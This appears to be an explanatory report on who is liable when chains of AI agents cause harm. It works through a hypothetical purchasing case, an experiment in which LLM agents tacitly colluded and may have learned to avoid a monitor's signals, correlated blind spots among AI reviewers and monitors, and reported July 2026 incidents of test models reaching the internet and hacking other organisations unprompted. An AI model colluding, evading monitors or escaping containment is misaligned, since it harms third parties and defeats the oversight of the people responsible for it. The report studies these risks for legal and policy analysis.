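| Monitoring and reporting, penalty cut to $80,000 | 6 | 6 × $80,000 = $480,000 | $100,000 | $580,000 |

Monitoring would cost $100,000 and prevent $4,000,000 of harm to the public, but under the full penalty the vendor is $2,100,000 better off not monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman propose lower penalties for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. With a penalty of $80,000 for each reported breach, the vendor prefers to monitor.

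The reduced penalty for reporting a breach also has to be lower than the expected penalty for hiding it. A vendor that keeps its records and stays silent faces an expected penalty of $500,000 per breach. If it deletes the records, the chance of discovery falls back to one in ten and the expected penalty falls to $100,000, which is still more than the $80,000 penalty for reporting. A reduced penalty of $150,000 would have given the vendor a reason to monitor its agents and then delete what it found, unless deleting records carried a separate penalty.

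A vendor that pays $480,000 for $6,000,000 of harm has little reason to sell fewer risky products. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour keeping a basic penalty for every offence and adding heavy penalties for companies that failed to monitor, report or cooperate. US sentencing guidelines have similarly set lower fines since 1991 for companies that have an effective compliance programme or report themselves. The discount should apply only to fines, because reducing compensation as well would make the shopkeeper fund the vendor's reward for good behaviour.

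The analysis fits AI agents well in one respect, because their logs can record far more than any employee would remember, which makes monitoring riskier for the vendor. However, monitoring improves employees' behaviour partly because they fear being caught, whereas with agents it helps because a vendor that finds a fault can repair every copy at once. A discount could also reward a compliance programme that exists only on paper. A regulator could guard against this by testing the vendor's monitoring with certificates the regulator has forged.

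*Caremark* creates a similar incentive within the company. Directors who avoid bad news by having no reporting system at all can be liable under the first half of the test, although the risk is small because so few claims succeed.

### Bonds and firebreaks

Researchers at Google DeepMind have borrowed from corporate and financial regulation in two proposals. *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) starts from the possibility that human-level general ability will first appear in a network of narrower agents, where testing each agent separately would miss it. The paper treats a group of agents as one entity, as company law treats a firm, and also proposes rules for the markets in which agents trade. Every agent would have a verified legal owner. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous, as they do on stock exchanges.

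An agent would also have to post a bond before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. A bond helps when a company cannot pay, but only up to the amount of the bond. A $50,000 bond from the certification company would cover 5% of the shopkeeper's loss.

Agents with expensive safety checks could lose business to cheaper ones without them, so the proposal suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more. It also warns that whoever administers the market's rules could be captured by powerful interests or by the agents themselves. Many of the proposed measures do not exist yet.

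Tomašev and colleagues (February 2026) propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Software has nothing to pay with, so in practice accepting liability means that the vendor has promised in its contract to cover the loss. In the purchasing case, the orchestrator would have reached a firebreak when it hired the outside certification agent. Either the vendor would have had to guarantee that agent's work or the hotel group to approve the hire. The shopkeeper, who has no contract with anyone in the chain, would gain only indirectly, from the extra care.

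### Fining agents in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules and sanctions change what groups of agents do. Two AI agents each ran a firm that made the same two products. In every round they chose how much of each to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not message each other, but they could collude by each leaving one product to the other agent. The experiment used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs.

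Some pairs had no rules, and others had instructions that banned collusion. For the rest, a conventional program monitored the market for signs of collusion. It issued a warning first, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits against their fines. Each condition had 90 runs.

| | No rules | Written ban | Warnings, fines and suspensions |
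|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban did not reliably change average severity. With two GPT-5 Mini agents, severity rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban. Sanctions reduced average severity in all six pairings.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a standard condition for deterrence, pS ≥ G, where p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of the sanction and G is the gain from colluding. If colluding earns a firm an extra $300, the sanction must cost at least $1,500 when the chance of a sanction is 20%, but only $500 when it is 60%.

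The threat of sanctions alone did not deter the agents, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The researchers also measured severity by how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's market was. These were among the signs the program watched for, so agents may have learned to avoid them while restraining competition in some other way. The fall in profits does not settle this, because it includes the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out much of real business.

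The fines worked on agents whose task was to make a profit. An online marketplace could impose similar fines on pricing agents by writing them into its terms of use. Fines would have little effect on a checking subagent, which has no profit to lose.

### Reviewers that share a blind spot

A second signature is useful because the second person may notice what the first one missed. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things, and even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

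Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors tell you nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. In the main test r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. No number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

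Kohli's corresponding figures for people range from 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison is biased in people's favor, because a mistake made by most of the 100 people would have counted as the right answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The table applies the formula to a pair of reviewers.

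| | Correlation of errors | What two reviewers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 2.00 |
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.54 to 1.82 |
| AI judges in Kohli's main test | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| AI forecasters | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Suppose the vendor uses two checking subagents, each of which misses 10% of false certificates. If their errors were independent, both would miss a given false certificate 1% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, both would miss it about 4.5% of the time. The second checker is still worth having, but a vendor that assumed independence would underestimate the risk of both missing it by more than three-quarters.

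Using a different model for the second review helps somewhat, though the gain may come from that model being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, and a cheaper model from another company was no better than Opus.

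*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families makes errors less correlated but leaves a shared blind spot. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market experiment, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

This is a problem for *Distributional AGI Safety*, which relies on several layers of defence and acknowledges that they are robust only if they mostly fail for different reasons. If the orchestrator, the checker, the auditor and the overseer that rules on the bond all run on similar models, one convincing forgery may get past all four.

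A different source of information makes a vendor's checks more independent than another opinion does. An automatic register check can fail if the register is out of date or offline, but those failures have little to do with whether a language model would rate a claim as plausible. A human reviewer also has different blind spots from the agents, provided the reviewer looks at the register before seeing the agents' conclusions.

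## Statutes and court rulings on chains of AI suppliers and users

A vendor has more reason to build in a register check if the law makes it liable for leaving one out. A Solicitors Journal survey of several legal systems found no court case directly about who is liable when an AI agent causes a loss. Legislatures have gone a little further. The European Union has extended its rules on defective products to software, and California has banned one defence that AI companies might have used, but neither law mentions groups of agents.

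### Who counts as a manufacturer in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. It covers products that first reach the market or go into use after 8 December 2026. digitalhandwerk.rocks' *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) explains that older products stay under a 1985 directive, and that lawyers disputed whether the older directive covered software.

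The directive's new definition of a product includes software. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's rules, software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name. The vendor in the purchasing case is therefore a manufacturer. The language model is a component of the vendor's product, so the developer can be liable for a defective model, and the vendor is liable for it too. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the vendor's design. The hotel group would become a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the product without the vendor's consent and then used or supplied the modified version. Changing a spending limit would hardly be a substantial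 modification.

Outside agents are harder to classify under the directive, which treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The vendor is liable for such a service if the vendor connected it to the product or consented to the connection. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands.

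That explanation fits a customer who connects a voice assistant to a fridge. In the purchasing case, however, the vendor's orchestrator found and hired the certification agent. The vendor could argue that it only made the connection possible, and the shopkeeper could reply that the vendor's product made the connection. The shopkeeper's argument seems stronger, because no customer helped choose the agent.

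Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. If a vendor builds a commercial product on an exempt AI model, the vendor is liable for the model's defects, but the model's makers are not.

### What the victim must prove

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how other products will affect it if the manufacturer could expect them to be connected to it. If a vendor sells an orchestrator to work with other agents, the court must therefore consider how those agents affect the orchestrator. The court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and such a failure would count against the checking subagent.

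The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

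These rules could help a great deal when the defendants hold thousands of log entries. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a vendor that never kept logs could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The shopkeeper would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

Companies responsible for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable. The vendor would owe the shopkeeper the same amount even if hotel staff had ignored an alert, though it might recover part of the money from the hotel group under national law. A contract cannot limit what the victim receives, but it can affect how companies share the cost. For example, a manufacturer may agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier. A vendor that signed such a clause with a small maker of checking software would bear that supplier's share as well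 as its own.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for software they can still update. They cannot avoid liability by proving that an update introduced the defect after the sale, or that the product became unsafe only because they failed to supply a safety update.

### Whom the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used exclusively for business, or for data used for business even part of the time. The directive does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship, could not have used the directive to recover the money.

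A directive does not bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only three of the 27 member states as having finished statutes: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Five others, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. Germany published its statute on 27 October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to digitalhandwerk.rocks. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is outside the EU.

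Some differences between countries will remain. In Germany a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland does not allow this defence. A vendor might use it for an interaction between agents that no researcher had seen before, but it would not work for an invented certificate, because that kind of error is already familiar.

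### The AI Act and the withdrawn directive

The EU's AI Act is mainly about preventing harm, and regulators enforce it with fines. It calls the company that puts an AI system on the market the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer", so the hotel group would be a deployer.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new provider and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply models, tools or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools or components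 are exempt from this requirement, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. If the hotel group used its purchasing agent to screen job applicants, the group could become the provider of a high-risk system. Buying heaters is not on the list, so Article 25 would probably not apply to the heater purchase.

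These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending regulation, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the Act's main list of high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028. Once the rules apply, a breach could also help victims in court, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule may be presumed defective.

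The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have filled some of the gaps in product liability. It covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did.

*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether AI needed new liability rules. Socialist and Green members wanted them, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Her reply overlooks that liability law compensates people who are harmed, whereas fines under the AI Act go to public authorities.

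### California's ban on blaming the software

California's statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, give a reason for such a rule, though they are not writing about California. They argue that a company that blames a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and decided to use it. The four companies in the purchasing case all developed or used AI, so none of them could defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agents had acted on their own.

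However, AB 316 does not make anyone liable. The shopkeeper still has to prove that a company was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the fire. Defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was more at fault. With four companies behind the group of agents, the second argument is likely to be more useful, since each company can blame the others.

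### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a statute on who pays for harm caused by AI agents. According to The Regulatory Review, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require consumers' agents to work under limited authorisation and keep records of what they do, and would have NIST identify technical standards for how agents prove who they are. The bill's main purpose is to regulate access to online platforms, but the records would also help victims.

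The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

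The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might then hold nobody liable. Bessent's argument works only if such gaps in liability are small, but Rossini still saw essential ones on 2 December 2026, especially for model developers (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026).

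### Official guidance in Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is guidance and gives nobody a right to sue. In May 2026 IMDA also published a discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, but it reached no firm conclusions. In July the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, published its final statement on how the law of England and Wales applies to harm caused by AI. That statement is not binding either, and it covers AI in general, not agents specifically.

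According to Solicitors Journal, both documents conclude that contract and negligence law can handle many cases but need some adaptation. Contracts do little for an outsider such as the shopkeeper, who would have to show that someone was careless with a system whose behaviour is hard to predict or reconstruct. The Singapore paper discusses strict liability as one option. Some people think this rule would make compensation more certain, while others fear it would discourage companies from using agents and treat careful companies like careless ones.

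The UK statement accepts that vicarious liability is hard to apply to software, but an employer may be vicariously liable for harm a human employee causes by using AI at work. In England the hotel group could therefore be liable for the staff who ignored the alert, without the court having to treat any software as an employee.

### What courts have decided so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website said they could not. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this a "remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts,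 and the chatbot's supplier was not a party to the case.

In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for false AI-generated summaries in its search results (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google had argued that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own. If other courts agree, the certification company could not defend itself by saying that everyone knows language models invent things.

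Unlike those two cases, *Mobley v. Workday* involved a chain of companies. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case against Workday continue. Workday was not the employer, but US discrimination statutes also cover an employer's "agent", and the judge held that Workday could be one if employers had given it the task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge also let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim.

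The agent in that ruling is the software company, not the software. This supports the view that the hotel group's vendor, not its orchestrator, would be the legal agent. But the judge was interpreting discrimination statutes at an early stage of the case and did not find that Workday had discriminated. The ruling also did not cover companies further up the chain, such as the developer of a model the screening software runs on.

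*Amazon v. Perplexity* is about agents that enter another company's systems. Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary browser. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, finding strong evidence that the company had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

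If the judge's view prevails, a user cannot authorise an agent to enter a website whose owner forbids it, and an orchestrator could not pass such permission on to a subagent. The case also shows that a website is likely to sue the company that built and ran the agent, as Amazon did, rather than the customers who used it to shop.

The nearest case on contracts made between two companies' programs is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A failure in Quoine's systems led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. This approach worked because the program followed fixed rules, but nobody at the certification company wrote a rule from which a court could work out what its agent was going to charge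 or report.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got onto the open internet and broke into other organisations' systems, although no human had told them to. Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody is quite sure who is liable.

The number of companies is less of an obstacle here than in the purchasing case. A developer that tests its own model is also its deployer and user. If an outside evaluator runs the test, at least two companies are involved, and a court would have to determine which of them controlled internet access and who was supposed to monitor the test.

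A criminal case would be difficult, because the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and a company that meant its test to stay isolated did not intend a break-in. A negligence claim is more promising. The hacked organisation could argue that a careful company would have isolated the test properly, and in California the developer could not use its model's autonomy as a defence. But the organisation may have lost only money, such as the cost of investigating the break-in, and US negligence law often does not compensate purely financial loss.

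The Product Liability Directive would not help a hacked company either, because only individuals can claim under it. Someone whose private files were destroyed might have a claim, but it is unclear whether running an internal test counts as putting a product into use. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

Regulators have more power over the developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act. According to The Next Web, it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. In the United States, the White House's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents and repair any harm, but a victim cannot sue on the basis of such a warning.

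### The purchasing case in Germany and California

Suppose the hotel is in Germany, and the purchasing agent and the heaters both came onto the market in 2027. Of the shopkeeper's $1,000,000 loss, $850,000 is stock, fittings and lost trade, and $150,000 is furniture and belongings in the shopkeeper's flat above the shop. The Product Liability Directive covers only the $150,000. For the rest, the shopkeeper has to prove fault under ordinary German law. A company that owned the shop would be in the same position.

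The table shows what would make each defendant liable.

| | Germany, private belongings | Germany, business property | California, whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer or seller of the heaters | A defective heater, for an importer that brought it in from outside the EU | Carelessness | A defective heater |
| Vendor | A defective purchasing agent that caused the fire | Carelessness | Carelessness |
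| Developer | A defective model that made the purchasing agent defective | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| Certification company | Unclear, because it sells a service but may have built its own agent | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| Hotel group | Carelessness | Carelessness | Carelessness |

The easiest company to hold liable in either place may be one that has nothing to do with AI. California's courts have long held sellers as well as manufacturers liable for defective goods, even when the victim was a bystander, so the shopkeeper would have to prove only that a defective heater started the fire. In Germany, the same proof would be enough against the importer, if there was one, but only for damage to the private belongings.

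The shopkeeper's German claim against the vendor depends on whether a purchasing program can "cause" a fire by ordering a dangerous heater. The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not defective just because it printed harmful health advice. The vendor would say that its software merely relied on bad information. The shopkeeper has a good reply, since the software, unlike a newspaper, also placed the order.

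In Germany, the best evidence of carelessness in the claim for business property is the ignored alert, which implicates the hotel group. Proving that the vendor or the developer was careless would be harder without the presumptions in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. In California, the shopkeeper could collect the whole loss from any one company found careless, because the state keeps joint and several liability for financial losses such as destroyed stock. A Californian court might also treat the purchasing agent as a product and hold the vendor liable without proof of fault, but the state's courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

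### Questions no court has decided

No court has ruled on whether a vendor consents to an outside agent that its orchestrator chose. AB 316 raises the same difficulty, because the hotel group clearly used the orchestrator but may not have "used" a certification agent it had never heard of. If it did not, the statute would not stop the group from blaming that agent's autonomy, but the group would still have to explain why its staff ignored the alert.

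No court has decided whether a group of agents can be defective when each agent works properly alone, or whether a company counts as knowing what one of its subagents has recorded. The reasoning in *Mobley* might extend from the software vendor to the developer of the underlying model, but employers delegate applicant screening to the vendor and may not know which model it uses. No victim has yet asked a court to apply the rule from *Summers v. Tice* to identical agents with different owners.
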